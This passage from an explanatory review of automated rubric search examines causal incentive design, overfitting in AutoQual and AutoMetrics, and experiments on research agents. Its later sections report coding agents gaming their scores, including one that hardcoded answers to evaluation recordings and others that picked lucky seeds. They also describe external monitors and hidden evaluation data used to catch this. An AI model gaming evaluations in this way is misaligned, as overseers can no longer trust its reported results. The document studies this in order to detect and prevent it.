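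$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; f(x+a) - c(a;x)$$

A separate causal model determines how the change affects $Y$, the outcome the rule is meant to encourage. The rule creates *improvement* if average $Y$ rises after people respond to it. Otherwise, it encourages *gaming*.

Their running example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or good engineers may simply be more likely to contribute. Past data can show the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions improves engineers only in the first case. In the second, it just produces more contributions. Similarly, reviews with exact measurements may be popular because measurements are useful, or because people who bother to measure things also write good reviews.

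Miller and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose a procedure can always find a rule that encourages improvement, or correctly report that none exists. Apply it to any two causally linked variables, $A$ and $B$, where the goal is to improve $B$ and people can change only $A$. If $A$ causes $B$, such a rule exists and the procedure will find it. If $B$ causes $A$, changing $A$ can't affect $B$, so the procedure will report that no rule exists. The result therefore shows which variable causes the other. Repeating this for every linked pair gives the direction of every causal link, which observational data generally can't provide. Anyone who can reliably design good incentives must therefore have causal knowledge, at least implicitly.

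The proof depends on several assumptions:

- People respond at least approximately optimally, and the designer knows what each change costs them.
- The causal graph has no loops, and no hidden factor affects two of its variables at once.
- Wherever one variable causes another, some change to the cause raises the average of the effect. This holds for a broad class of models, but fails if, for example, a change helps half of people and hurts the other half equally.

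The theorem is also about a procedure that works every time, so a particular rubric chosen purely for its predictive score may still happen to reward improvement. Miller and colleagues say that these are "not hardness results per se". A designer can run an experiment to find the causal direction.

They also show that a rule can reward something that doesn't cause the outcome and still improve the outcome. Suppose $X$ causes the outcome $Y$, $Y$ causes $Z$, and the rule rewards only $Z$. Whether $Y$ improves depends on how changing $X$ affects the effort of changing $Z$. If it is easier to change $X$ and $Z$ together than to change $Z$ alone, people raise both, and $Y$ goes up. If changing $X$ makes no difference to that effort, people change only $Z$. If raising $X$ makes it harder to raise $Z$, people lower $X$, and $Y$ gets worse. For instance, a site might reward photos of a product after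 a year of wear. The photo may add little to the review, but the easiest way to get one is to use the product for a year. Once generating a convincing photo becomes easier than that, the same rubric can stop encouraging good reviews.

Later work questions how neatly features divide into causal and non-causal ones. *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) argues that people often change an observable feature indirectly, by changing something unobserved that affects it. A review can gain detail because the reviewer tested the product more thoroughly or copied the specification sheet, and a judge scoring "detail specificity" may not distinguish the two. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether detail in itself is causal. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) keeps the causal framework, with a separate category for unobserved variables, and offers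 a learning algorithm that accounts for both people's changes to their features and the resulting changes in outcomes.

A policy in training fits the assumption about responses fairly well, perhaps better than people do, because training pushes it towards whatever earns a higher score. But a human reviewer who wants to describe a year of wear has to wait a year, while a language model can write the description in a second. A non-causal criterion can still work for human writers when making real improvements also makes the criterion easier to meet, and this may not be true for a policy at all.

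Causal knowledge also has to be about the right outcome. If $Y$ is the number of helpful votes, posting a review on the day a product launches causes $Y$ to rise, because the review spends more time at the top of the page. A rule that gets people to post on launch day therefore creates improvement under the formal definition, even if none of them has had time to use the product.

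## What criterion-search systems selected in published tests

Published tests of criterion search mostly report how closely the finished rubric agrees with the target score. How much that agreement means depends on which data the researchers kept out of the search and what besides quality affects the target score. AutoQual had thousands of labels, but it is unclear how it divided them between search and testing. AutoMetrics had separate test data but sometimes only a few dozen labels to learn from.

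### How well AutoQual predicts votes and clicks

Lan and colleagues tested the ten chosen criteria, combined by linear regression, on the four sets of 2,000 Amazon reviews and the 20,000 reviews from Meituan. They averaged the results of five runs. The figures below are Spearman correlations between predicted and actual scores.

| Method | Meituan | Cell phones | Office products | Clothing | Grocery |
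|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language model scoring reviews directly | 0.124 | 0.061 | −0.042 | 0.132 | 0.053 |
| Regression on word frequencies | 0.331 | 0.527 | 0.522 | 0.595 | 0.412 |
| Small language model fine-tuned on the scores | 0.566 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.782 | 0.677 |
| AutoQual's ten criteria | 0.566 | 0.699 | 0.665 | 0.628 | 0.719 |
| AutoQual's criteria plus the small model | 0.583 | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.801 | 0.792 |

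Ten readable criteria did about as well as the fine-tuned model on Meituan and cell phones, better on groceries, and much worse on clothing. Even without fine-tuning, the small model's numerical representations of the reviews reached 0.736 on clothing. Lan and colleagues nevertheless use clothing as their case study, and they argue that the small model "lags behind our method" because it can't explicitly capture features like AutoQual's.

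The ten clothing criteria therefore miss something that predicts votes. It could be something readers value, or it could be which product the review is about. A network can detect the brand or item, and reviews of popular items have more readers who might vote. If the network relies on this, part of its higher accuracy would come from predicting exposure, and the less accurate rubric might be the better guide to quality.

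The grocery results also depend on the measure. Adding the small model to the criteria raised the rank correlation from 0.719 to 0.792, but it also raised the average error from 0.026 to 0.048 on vote counts scaled from 0 to 1. The combination is therefore better for sorting reviews but worse for predicting vote counts.

The paper describes no holdout set, but the reported correlations suggest that the authors kept some reviews out of the fitting when they tested the regressions. A fine-tuned network can come close to memorising 2,000 reviews, so testing it on its own training data would probably have given a correlation near 1, higher than those reported. The authors could still have selected the criteria on the whole dataset. Readers can check this in the released code.

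Luck can't explain most of AutoQual's accuracy. With 2,000 labels, the best ten of 200 useless criteria reach a combined correlation of only about 0.17. Adding that much luck to a real correlation of 0.60 would raise the total to about 0.61.

Possible overlap between the reviews the system read and the test data matters more for the ablations, which removed one part of the system at a time, because the differences are small. The average correlation fell by 0.017 without reflection, by 0.034 without the invented evaluators, and by 0.054 without the comparison of high and low scorers (0.10 in clothing). The comparison step is also the one that reads reviews along with their scores, so it would look a little more useful than it is if some of those reviews were in the test data.

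Lan and colleagues also replaced reflection with long-term memory from searches on the other four datasets. This version's average came within 0.007 of the full system's, and its agent used 45% fewer tokens. They conclude that experience carries over between tasks; biases presumably do too.

### The ten criteria for clothing

The list for clothing, shoes and jewelry contains:

- review length
- sentence simplicity, measured by the average number of words per sentence
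- specific details, such as fabric or heel height
- explicit statements that the reviewer wants to help other shoppers
- comparisons with other styles, items or brands
- use for particular occasions or activities
- performance after washing or long wear
- the reviewer's past experience with the type of clothing or brand
- emotional expression
- a focus on objective qualities as opposed to personal stories

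Lan and colleagues did not test any of these criteria for confounding, so the concerns here are inferred from the criteria's descriptions. Review length is the most obvious concern. It may also raise scores on several other criteria, since a long review has more room for comparisons, occasions and washing results. Mentions of past experience might identify prolific reviewers whose posts more people see.

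Statements of helpful intent may be more common among careful reviewers, and readers may reward the care. The criterion would then be informative about existing reviews but nearly useless as advice, because anyone can add such a statement. Performance after washing looks like the safest of the ten criteria, since buyers can't learn it from a product page and a reviewer normally has to own the item for a while to report it.

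Emotional expression is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report whether emotional reviews get more votes or fewer. It measures importance by mutual information, which has no sign, and doesn't give the regression weights. Emotional reviews may get more votes, perhaps because they come with very high or very low star ratings. They may also get fewer, which would fit with objectivity being on the same list. An editor who used the list as writing advice could encourage something readers dislike.

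Lan and colleagues point out that people can remove a criterion that is "predictive but normatively undesirable" once they see it on the list, which is an advantage over a black-box model. People are more likely to catch a criterion that looks suspicious, such as length, than one like expertise, which sounds desirable whether or not it is the reason for the votes.

### How AutoMetrics builds a rubric from a few dozen ratings

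*AutoMetrics*, by Michael Ryan and colleagues at Stanford University and American Express, describes a system with four steps: generate, retrieve, regress and report.

To *generate* candidates, it gives a language model some high-rated and low-rated texts and prompts it to describe how they differ. By default, the system produces ten judges that each score one criterion, five judges with a written description of every score from 1 to 5, one judge that is given rated examples, and one judge whose prompt an optimiser has tuned so that its scores match the ratings.

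It adds these judges to a library of 48 existing metrics, including readability formulas and reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. A search tool and a language model then *retrieve* the 30 most relevant candidates based on their written descriptions, without using the ratings.

The *regress* step turns the candidates into a rubric. With 30 metrics and perhaps 40 ratings, ordinary regression could fit the ratings almost perfectly and still predict nothing. AutoMetrics uses *partial least squares*, which first combines all the metrics into one score. If $X$ holds the standardised metric values and $y$ the ratings, it looks for the weights $w$, with a total length of 1, whose combined score varies most closely with the ratings:

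$$w^* = \arg\max_{\lVert w\rVert = 1} \operatorname{cov}(Xw, y)^2$$

The solution is proportional to $X^\top y$ (with $y$ centred on its mean), so each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. A regression on the weighted sum of the metrics then produces the predictions. AutoMetrics keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, positive or negative, and refits the model. Finally, it drops any generated judge with a negative weight, because those judges' scores are meant to rise with quality.

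These weights ignore overlap between metrics. Suppose two copies of one criterion each correlate 0.4 with the ratings, and a different criterion correlates 0.3. The weights are then in the ratio 4:4:3, so the duplicated criterion makes up 73% of the total. AutoQual's selection rule would reject the copy. In an AutoMetrics rubric for travel plans, the two largest weights belong to "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences", which seem to measure much the same thing. However, estimating the overlap among 30 metrics from 40 ratings would also produce errors, and the cruder rule may well be better with so little data.

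The *report* lists the chosen metrics with their weights, and adds a warning if the rubric's correlation with the ratings is not statistically significant.

### Results on five tasks

Ryan and colleagues measured accuracy with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of text pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a $\tau$ of 0.3 means the two rankings agree on 65% of pairs. The researchers ran each test with two language models as judges, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B. The plain judge in the table received the instructions written for the human raters, or a one-line question where there were none.

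| Task | Rated texts | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | AutoMetrics, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 360 | 0.272 | 0.321 | 0.294 | 0.316 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 20,324 | 0.259 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.342 |
| Product descriptions | 100 | 0.161 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.382 |
| Accepted code edits | 5,204 | 0.069 | 0.160 | 0.025 | 0.145 |
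| Travel plans | 72 | 0.199 | −0.034 | 0.276 | 0.365 |

The paper's claim that AutoMetrics beat every alternative on all five tasks is true only with Qwen3-32B. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoMetrics matched the best existing metric on chatbot helpfulness, and its ranking of travel plans had no useful relation to the ratings.

This failure occurred despite promising candidates. On the validation plans, the four kinds of judge that AutoMetrics generates by default had average correlations between 0.45 and 0.51 with GPT-4o-mini, but the combined rubric scored −0.03 on the test plans. The paper doesn't explain the drop, but a rubric selected on a few dozen plans could easily fail this way.

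The travel results are also less certain than they look. AutoMetrics used 37 of the 72 plans for training, which leaves at most 35 for testing. With 35 plans, $\tau$ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.12. The paper's confidence intervals probably leave out the uncertainty from having so few test plans. They come from five reruns, which seem to have used the same test plans because a fixed existing metric got exactly the same score every time. With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics scored 0.365 and the plain judge scored 0.276, a gap too small to mean much on this task.

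### Evidence of chance correlation in small samples

The AutoMetrics ablations are the most direct published evidence that a criterion search can do worse when it has too many candidates for the number of labels available. Ryan and colleagues ran the system on validation data with only the generated judges, with only the existing metrics, and with both. They made no design choices using the test sets.

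With 37 travel plans for training, the generated judges alone reached a correlation of 0.433. Adding the existing metrics lowered this to 0.329. With 57 product descriptions, adding them lowered the correlation from 0.503 to 0.474, a drop within the margin of error. On the much larger set of chatbot replies, adding them raised it from 0.308 to 0.387. The paper suggests that existing metrics are noisy predictors on unfamiliar tasks, and that a small sample can't filter out those that fit by luck. This is plausible, since with 37 labels the best of 30 useless metrics would have a correlation of nearly 0.4, positive or negative.

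Changing the number of retrieved candidates had a similar effect. Keeping 30 candidates instead of five before the regression lowered the correlation from 0.385 to 0.329 on travel plans but raised it from 0.336 to 0.387 on chatbot replies.

The tasks in these comparisons differ in more than sample size. A further experiment varied the number of training examples within a task. On code edits, the generated judges alone did better than the full set with 10 or 20 examples and worse with many. AutoMetrics therefore leaves out the existing metrics by default when a user provides fewer than 80 examples.

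Accuracy levelled off at about 80 examples on all three tasks in this experiment, two of which were tested with up to 640. This doesn't show that 80 labels are enough to identify the right criteria, because most of the generated judges are sensible to begin with and the final weights are often similar. In one rubric for simplified sentences, the five weights range only from 1.61 to 1.71 in magnitude, so the rubric is close to a plain average and choosing one sensible judge over another makes little difference. On code edits, accuracy levelled off while the rubric was still a poor predictor.

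Averaging metrics also makes the results vary less between runs. On product descriptions, the single best metric gave 0.353 ± 0.23 (95% interval across runs), while averaging five gave 0.474 ± 0.03.

Small samples can affect the wording of a criterion as well as its weight. The level descriptions for "Cultural and Local Integration" mention snow monkeys, winter lights in Sapporo, and the Japanese custom of eating KFC at Christmas. A plan gets a 2 if, for example, it has "no mention of KFC for Christmas". The language model evidently based this general criterion on a well-rated plan for a trip to Japan. A judge may ignore these details when it scores a plan for Hawaii, but the regression would not fix the wording.

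### What the sensitivity and stability tests leave out

Ryan and colleagues also tested whether the rubrics respond to quality itself. They had a language model make some texts worse and rewrite others without changing their quality, for example by rephrasing or replacing words with synonyms. With scores scaled to a common range, they defined

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[s_i^{\text{worse}} < s_i^{\text{orig}}\right] \qquad \text{stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|s_i^{\text{orig}} - s_i^{\text{same}}\right|$$

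Sensitivity is the share of worsened texts that get a lower score than the originals. Across the three tasks tested, it ranged from 81% to 98%, against 50% for random scores. Stability also beat a random baseline on all three.

These tests check more than agreement with ratings because they change the text. They show that a rubric can usually detect obvious damage, but they don't test whether a text can score higher without being better. A rubric that only counted words might pass both tests if the worsened versions tended to leave things out, since swapping synonyms barely changes the length. Padding a text would reveal this flaw, but the tests don't include padding.

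The stability scores may also be somewhat too high. The language model that writes the same-quality rewrites is instructed to return the original text if any change would do harm, and an unchanged text will normally get the same score. Language models also both damage the texts and judge them, so the two steps may rely on the same standard of what counts as worse. As a check, a colleague of the authors rated 150 sentence pairs, 90 of which contained damaged sentences. The colleague's sensitivity was 83%, so the damage was usually visible to a human.

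### Criteria from preference pairs

Auto-Rubric, the system in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labelled with the preferred answer. For each pair, a language model writes criteria, and a judge uses them to pick an answer. If the judge picks the wrong one, the model revises the criteria, up to ten times. The system selects criteria without ranking them by predictive score.

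With human labels, 95.8% of the resulting criteria picked the right answer for their own pair. This is weak evidence for the criteria, because the model has the right answer while it revises them, and any two answers differ in dozens of ways.

Auto-Rubric then keeps the criteria that differ most in meaning. It represents each criterion as a vector and looks for the set $R$ with the highest *coding rate*,

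$$C = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|} E_R^\top E_R\right)$$

where the columns of $E_R$ are the vectors and $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance. The value increases with the volume that the vectors span, so a second wording of the same idea adds almost nothing. The search stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which a language model sorted under five headings.

Selecting criteria for diversity doesn't use the labels, so it can't favour criteria that match them by luck, but it also can't discard a criterion that explained one pair by accident. That limitation may not matter much when most of the criteria are reasonable. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, Qwen3-32B was right 75.6% of the time without a rubric, 79.1% with randomly selected criteria, and 82.3% with the diverse set, so random selection gave about half of the improvement.

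Xie and colleagues evaluated each of the five headings on held-out pairs with three measures. *Coverage* is the share of pairs for which the heading alone is enough to choose a winner, *precision* is the share of those choices that match the label, and *contribution* is how much the full rubric's accuracy drops when the heading is removed.

| Heading | Coverage (%) | Precision (%) | Contribution (points) |
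|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy and consistency | 91.9 | 62.8 | 4.4 |
| Compliance with requirements | 85.9 | 59.2 | 3.7 |
| Clarity and structure | 97.9 | 65.1 | 7.1 |
| Comprehensive coverage | 97.2 | 65.9 | 4.8 |
| Narrative and context | 71.9 | 68.2 | 3.7 |

Reporting the measures separately shows what a single correlation would hide. "Narrative and context" has the highest precision, but it picks the right answer in only 49% of all pairs because it often gives no verdict. Contribution, like AutoQual's conditional mutual information, measures what a criterion adds to the others, with the advantages of held-out data and interpretable units. AutoMetrics has no equivalent, since its weights depend on each metric's own correlation.

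All three measures still use the preference label as ground truth. "Clarity and structure" makes the largest contribution, and one of its checks is for headings, numbered steps or bullets. If raters like formatted answers regardless of content, "Clarity and structure" would score well on every measure. Xie and colleagues have some evidence against a bias towards style in the rubric as a whole. When they trained a model on preferences labelled using the rubric, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 54.2% to 57.0% after the benchmark adjusted for style. The win rate of a model trained with a leading reward model fell from 55.1% to 50.3%, according to figures they took from another paper.

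### Criteria from expert advice

A search can also work without labels. The system in *EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) gets its criteria from advice that experts have published on the web. For each instruction, such as a request to write a certain kind of text, it makes three web queries and draws up a list of criteria from the results of each. A language model merges the lists two at a time, rewrites the result as a checklist, and removes anything irrelevant to the instruction.

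According to Wadhwa and colleagues, the resulting criteria are often specific and not stated in the instruction. First drafts often fail to meet them, but a revision can meet them. When combined with criteria that a language model proposed by itself, they covered more of the criteria people value than the model's criteria did alone.

This search uses no target score, so a criterion can't match one by chance. It could also supply ideas that don't occur to a language model comparing high and low scorers. But expert advice is a proxy too. Guides may copy one another, and some of their authors write to attract search traffic. Without labels, we also can't tell how much each criterion should count, or whether readers of a particular site care about it. The most promising use may be to take candidate criteria from expert advice and use labelled data only to weight them, which would keep the count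 of possible outcomes valid.

### What agreement with a target score can show

Good agreement on held-out data largely rules out luck, but AutoQual's results on other tasks illustrate the difficulty of ruling out confounding. Lan and colleagues also tested it on texts that people had rated for persuasiveness and on marked student essays. A large language model scoring the texts directly reached correlations of 0.298 with the persuasiveness ratings and 0.361 with the essay marks, compared with −0.04 to 0.13 with votes and clicks. AutoQual's correlations were higher with votes and clicks (0.57 to 0.72) than with the ratings (0.432) or marks (0.545).

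One explanation is that votes and clicks depend heavily on things that show up in a text but don't make it better. A search would find these signs, while a model asked about quality would ignore them. Another is that language models have learned how people mark essays but not what shoppers find helpful. Showing the model 20 scored examples barely improved its predictions of votes, which is slight evidence against this explanation, though 20 examples may be too few. Either way, a rubric isn't a better measure of review quality just because it correlates more with votes than with essay marks.

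Low agreement is also ambiguous. A programmer may reject a good code edit because they are busy or have changed their mind. If half the variance in a target score is random noise, even a perfect measure of quality can't correlate with it above 0.71. AutoMetrics' weak results on code edits could therefore reflect a poor rubric, a noisy target, or both.

Sometimes the raters and the readers want different things. One of the five criteria that AutoMetrics chose for product descriptions is "Avoidance of Weaknesses", which rewards descriptions that leave out a product's drawbacks. This may be exactly what the raters wanted from advertising copy. More ratings of the same kind would make the criterion's weight more precise, but they couldn't show whether buyers are better off when a description leaves out that a cream may clog their pores.

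## Experiments on agents that reuse the same validation data

The published tests of criterion search mostly score a finished rubric, so they show little about how overfitting builds up during the search. Researchers have measured this directly in related agents that write code or train models. Like a criterion-search agent, these agents repeatedly propose a change, score it on labelled data, keep it if the score improves, and use the result to decide what to try next.

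Luck should affect a search for criteria as it affects a search for neural networks, because in both cases its effect depends on the number of labels, the number of attempts and the amount of feedback. But code can store the answers to individual examples, unlike a criterion such as "gives actionable advice". Many of these tasks also have labels that are simply correct, such as which animal a photo shows, so a model that scores higher on new data is usually a better model. A rubric that predicts votes better on new reviews, however, may only be better at predicting exposure. The experiments are therefore good evidence about chance correlations but much weaker evidence about confounded criteria.

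### Little overfitting with thousands of labels

Bertran and colleagues, who also derived the bound for one-bit feedback, ran the broadest test. They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus model eight tasks, including predicting income from census records, classifying images, training a small language model, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Each agent edited a training script, trained a model and submitted it for scoring on a validation set the agent couldn't see. It repeated this process up to several hundred times. The researchers also scored each new best model on a holdout set, but didn't show the agent those results.

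When agents received numerical scores as feedback, their validation and holdout results improved together on all eight tasks, and the researchers found no overfitting. The researchers then repeated the searches with one bit of feedback per submission, "improved" or "not improved". Over three runs per condition, these agents matched or slightly beat those given numerical scores on the holdout data in every task. On the five classification tasks, the gap between validation and holdout accuracy was at most 1.9 percentage points.

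Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between very different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a single bit of feedback. Rubric criteria may have smaller effects. A tenth criterion might add very little to the other nine, and with only 80 labels, a reported improvement will often be due to chance. One-bit feedback limits how much noise an agent can learn from, but it doesn't make each bit more reliable.

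### Checking a result with a short summary

The same researchers tested whether they could describe the successful strategies briefly. If everything an agent learned from the validation set fits into a few words, it can't include the quirks of thousands of examples. Each time an agent reached a new best score, a second agent read its records and summarised the strategy in at most 32 tokens. A third agent received the summary and the training data, but not the original code or the validation set, and trained its own model.

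This model matched the original's validation score to within 5%, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. All three failures were in image classification, where the summaries left out details that mattered, and doubling the summary length to 64 tokens didn't reduce the number of failures. With a blank summary, the third agent did only about as well as the original agent's first attempt, so the summaries contained useful information.

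Bertran and colleagues tested whether this check can detect overfitting by deliberately causing it. They gave the agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. In five of the eight tasks they also shrank the validation set, in one case to 200 images. The agents trained on the validation examples, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. At all 38 of these checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64, fresh agents given 128-token summaries failed to reproduce the validation score.

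Overfitting by training on the validation examples is unusually easy to catch, because the advantage can't be passed on through a summary to an agent without those examples. Choosing the criterion that scored best by luck from 200 plausible ones is a much subtler form of overfitting, and the stress test included nothing like it. Alarms are also more reliable when overfitting is common. In the stress test, 38 of 44 alarms were real, but in the ordinary searches, where there was no overfitting, all three failures to reproduce were false alarms.

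### A readable rubric is already a short description

A rubric automatically imposes a similar bottleneck. The judge scores a new review using only the review and the wording of the criteria, so anything the search learned from the votes has to be in that wording or in the weights. Unlike a fine-tuned network, ten criteria of 30 words each can't store which of 2,000 reviews were popular. This gives readable rubrics some protection against chance correlations.

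Summarising criteria gives no protection against confounded ones. "Mentions the product's original release" is five words long, and any judge that receives those words will reproduce the criterion's accuracy on new reviews from the same site. Confounded criteria may even survive summarising especially well, because many of them are simple. A preference for long reviews, for example, can be described in fewer than 32 tokens.

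The protection against fitting chance patterns also depends on how short the rubric is compared with the labels. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 32-token summary can carry about 530 bits. The labels of 5,000 images in ten equally common classes contain about 16,600 bits, far more than the summary can hold. But 80 yes-or-no labels contain at most 80 bits. Ordinary English uses only a fraction of its capacity, but a ten-criterion rubric of 400 tokens could still easily encode chance patterns in 80 ratings.

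The summary check could still help with the wording of individual criteria. For example, a short summary of AutoMetrics' criterion about local culture in travel plans would probably omit the snow monkeys and the KFC at Christmas. If a judge given only the summary predicts the ratings just as well, those details were unnecessary. If it predicts them less accurately, the details need testing on new plans, because they may have matched the original ratings by luck.

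### When the validation set is small

The main experiments by Bertran and colleagues used validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples, or five million tokens of text for the language model. A rubric search may have only 80 ratings.

An experiment in *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) shows how differently a search can go with very little data. The researchers wanted to shorten a benchmark of 107 computer tasks to 32 while still predicting the score an AI model would get on all 107. This is close to criterion search, since both involve choosing a small set of items that together predict a number. They gave a coding agent the results of six models and withheld those of a seventh. They scored each selection method by fitting it to five of the six models and measuring its prediction error on the sixth, rotating through all six.

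Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while the error on the held-out seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The validation results alone made the method look nearly perfect, but it was no better than the first attempt on the held-out model. The rotation didn't help, because the agent kept revising its method in response to the same six models. A single held-out model is a noisy test, but noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.01 and 4.00.

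Overfitting can also make a search discard a better answer it has already found. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent searching for a mathematical formula to fit some data. Within eight minutes, the agent had a simple formula that explained 96% of the variation in the development data and 59% in hidden data from outside the original range. Further optimisation on the development data moved the agent away from the candidate that generalised best.

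A bigger validation set isn't always better when the number of evaluations is limited. *RoboPhD* (2026) compares validation sets of 100 and 200 examples in searches limited to 1,500 evaluations in total. With GEPA, an existing prompt optimiser, the smaller set left room for about 13 candidates instead of 7. The smaller set led to better test scores in all eight paired comparisons. With so few candidates, finding a good one mattered more than measuring each one precisely. The opposite is true of a criterion search that has one fixed table of 80 ratings and a language model that can propose hundreds of criteria, because candidates are easy to produce and labels are scarce.

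### Agents that exploit the score

How much a search overfits can also depend on which agent runs it. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) gave two commercial agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the same task, instructions and time limit. Each had to write a program that uses an imperfect speech transcript to identify which verses of the Quran someone has recited. The agents were scored on the same 258 recordings they worked with.

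Codex hardcoded answers to particular recordings into its program in all three of its runs. Claude Code didn't do this in any of its three runs and stopped earlier, with about ten times as much error. The instructions didn't prohibit hardcoding, and the agents could see the right answers in the error reports. Askarbekuly and colleagues caution that three runs of each agent on one task can't establish a lasting trait.

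They then held out 107 recordings, removed the right answers from the error reports, told the agents about the held-out data, and isolated the runs from one another. The hardcoding disappeared, but because they made all four changes at once, the study can't show which of them stopped it. Codex had overfitted most in the first study, but on the held-out recordings its programs were better than Claude Code's at recognising and dividing up verses, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. One of Codex's programs did mistake other speech for a recitation.

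The error reports resemble the specific mistakes that Barlier and Skrlj show their search agent. A list of answers is hard to hide in a readable criterion, but many systems also measure criteria with code, and a Python function can easily contain such a list.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 report from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues found that limiting how often agents could see their score suppressed gaming only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, and submitted predictions to a remote service for scoring. They gamed the score in several ways, such as training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result. With any practical limit, they rationed their submissions and still gamed the score.

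This is consistent with the bounds for limited feedback, which cover only what an agent learns from the feedback itself. Some of the agents' shortcuts used real patterns in the data. On a set of coding problems, for example, an agent grouped solutions by which language model had probably written them and used the groups to predict which solutions were correct. This shortcut resembles a confounded criterion. An agent needs few submissions to find such a pattern, and the pattern is still there in new data.

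Some of these shortcuts passed tests on data that was deliberately different from the training data, such as harder problems from the same source. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. When they moved two of the agents' ideas from chat preferences to maths and coding, one worked on both and the other only on maths. For a review rubric, ratings from randomly assigned readers would be a stronger test than a new sample from the same site.

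### Hidden evaluation data

Another approach is to have a separate program score the agent's work. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIRA2* on 30 past Kaggle data-science competitions, with three 72-hour runs on each. They split the labelled data once, at random. The agents could train on 80% of it. The separate program scored their submissions on another 10%, whose labels the agents never saw, and the system used the last 10% only to choose the final submission.

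With this setup, the agents' average percentile rank among the competitors was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. When the agents instead scored their own work on splits of their choosing, the figures were 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of searching gained nothing. (The paper's text puts the benefit of hidden evaluation at 13.0 and 18.4 points, a little less than the 15.0 and 19.7 that these figures imply.)

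The final 10% contributed surprisingly little. Choosing the submission with the best score on the search data worked almost as well, and test performance kept rising with that method too. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that most of the "overfitting" in earlier agents was evaluation noise from lucky splits and bugs that inflated scores, rather than memorisation of the data. They add that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

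This suggests making measurement consistent in a criterion search before trying anything more elaborate. If every round uses a different sample of reviews, a criterion can win because its sample was easy to predict. A criterion can also win because the judge's prompt changed halfway through. Skipping the final holdout test because of this result would still be unwise, since luck can inflate scores far more in a search with 80 ratings.

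The holdout set also has to stay out of the search loop after its first use. *SoL-Pi* (2026), which describes a search for ways to make coding agents cheaper to run, runs the held-out test only after a candidate is final. If the candidate fails, it is rejected and no information goes back to the search. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) allows repeated tests, but requires a fresh sample for each finished candidate and divides the permitted risk of error among the tests.

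Fresh samples are expensive when people have to provide the ratings. Suppose a team tests ten rubrics in turn, each on 80 new ratings, and accepts a total risk of 5%. The team uses 800 ratings, and the worst-case margin for each rubric is about 0.19. If it had chosen one rubric first and used all 800 ratings to test it, the margin would have been about 0.05. Unless the team expects most of its rubrics to fail, it should probably choose one on the validation set and save the new ratings for the final test.

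### Auditing subgroups outside the agent

Hidden data protects the overall score, but that score can still conceal serious damage. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, had an agent improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in wildfires. The model predicted too much burning in several regions with few fires. Reducing predicted burning everywhere was an easy way to raise the overall score, but it makes the predictions worse for northern (boreal) forests that do burn.

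In one run, the agent's two best candidates were almost tied overall, at 0.6774 and 0.6767. In the boreal regions, the first scored 0.086 lower than the starting model, and the second only 0.004 lower. A monitoring program outside the agent sent a summary of the evidence to a separate language model acting as judge. The judge rejected the top scorer, and the run accepted the other candidate. The agent's instructions already required regional checks, but in a run without the monitor, it still found a mechanism that worsened results in the boreal regions.

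Srinivasan and Paragiri acknowledge that the evidence that this audit helps comes mainly from that one run. Their judge had an independent role, but it used the same language model as the agent and might miss the same problems. The underlying problem is arithmetical, though, and could occur in any search that averages over groups.

Of the remedies in these experiments, auditing criteria within age groups could help most against confounding. A correlation that comes only from exposure, like that of the original-release criterion, should mostly disappear among reviews of the same age. The audit requires that someone recorded the reviews' ages and thought to check them, and that each group has enough data. With 80 ratings in four equal groups, a useless criterion's correlation within a group has a standard deviation of about 0.23, so a useful criterion could easily appear to fail in one group.

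### A logged search with one final test

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tested a protocol with a fixed scoring program, a log of every version the agent tried (including failures), and a single holdout test at the end. The agent could edit one file, and its task was to combine forecasts of euro-area economic growth from 23 professional forecasters. Three independent searches made 661 attempts in total, all scored on the same 65 forecast dates. The study is one of the few with about as little data as a small rubric search.

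Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended. The table shows each method's typical error (root mean squared error) divided by the error from a simple average of the forecasts, so figures below 1 are improvements.

| Search | Attempts | Search data | Later data | Later data without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
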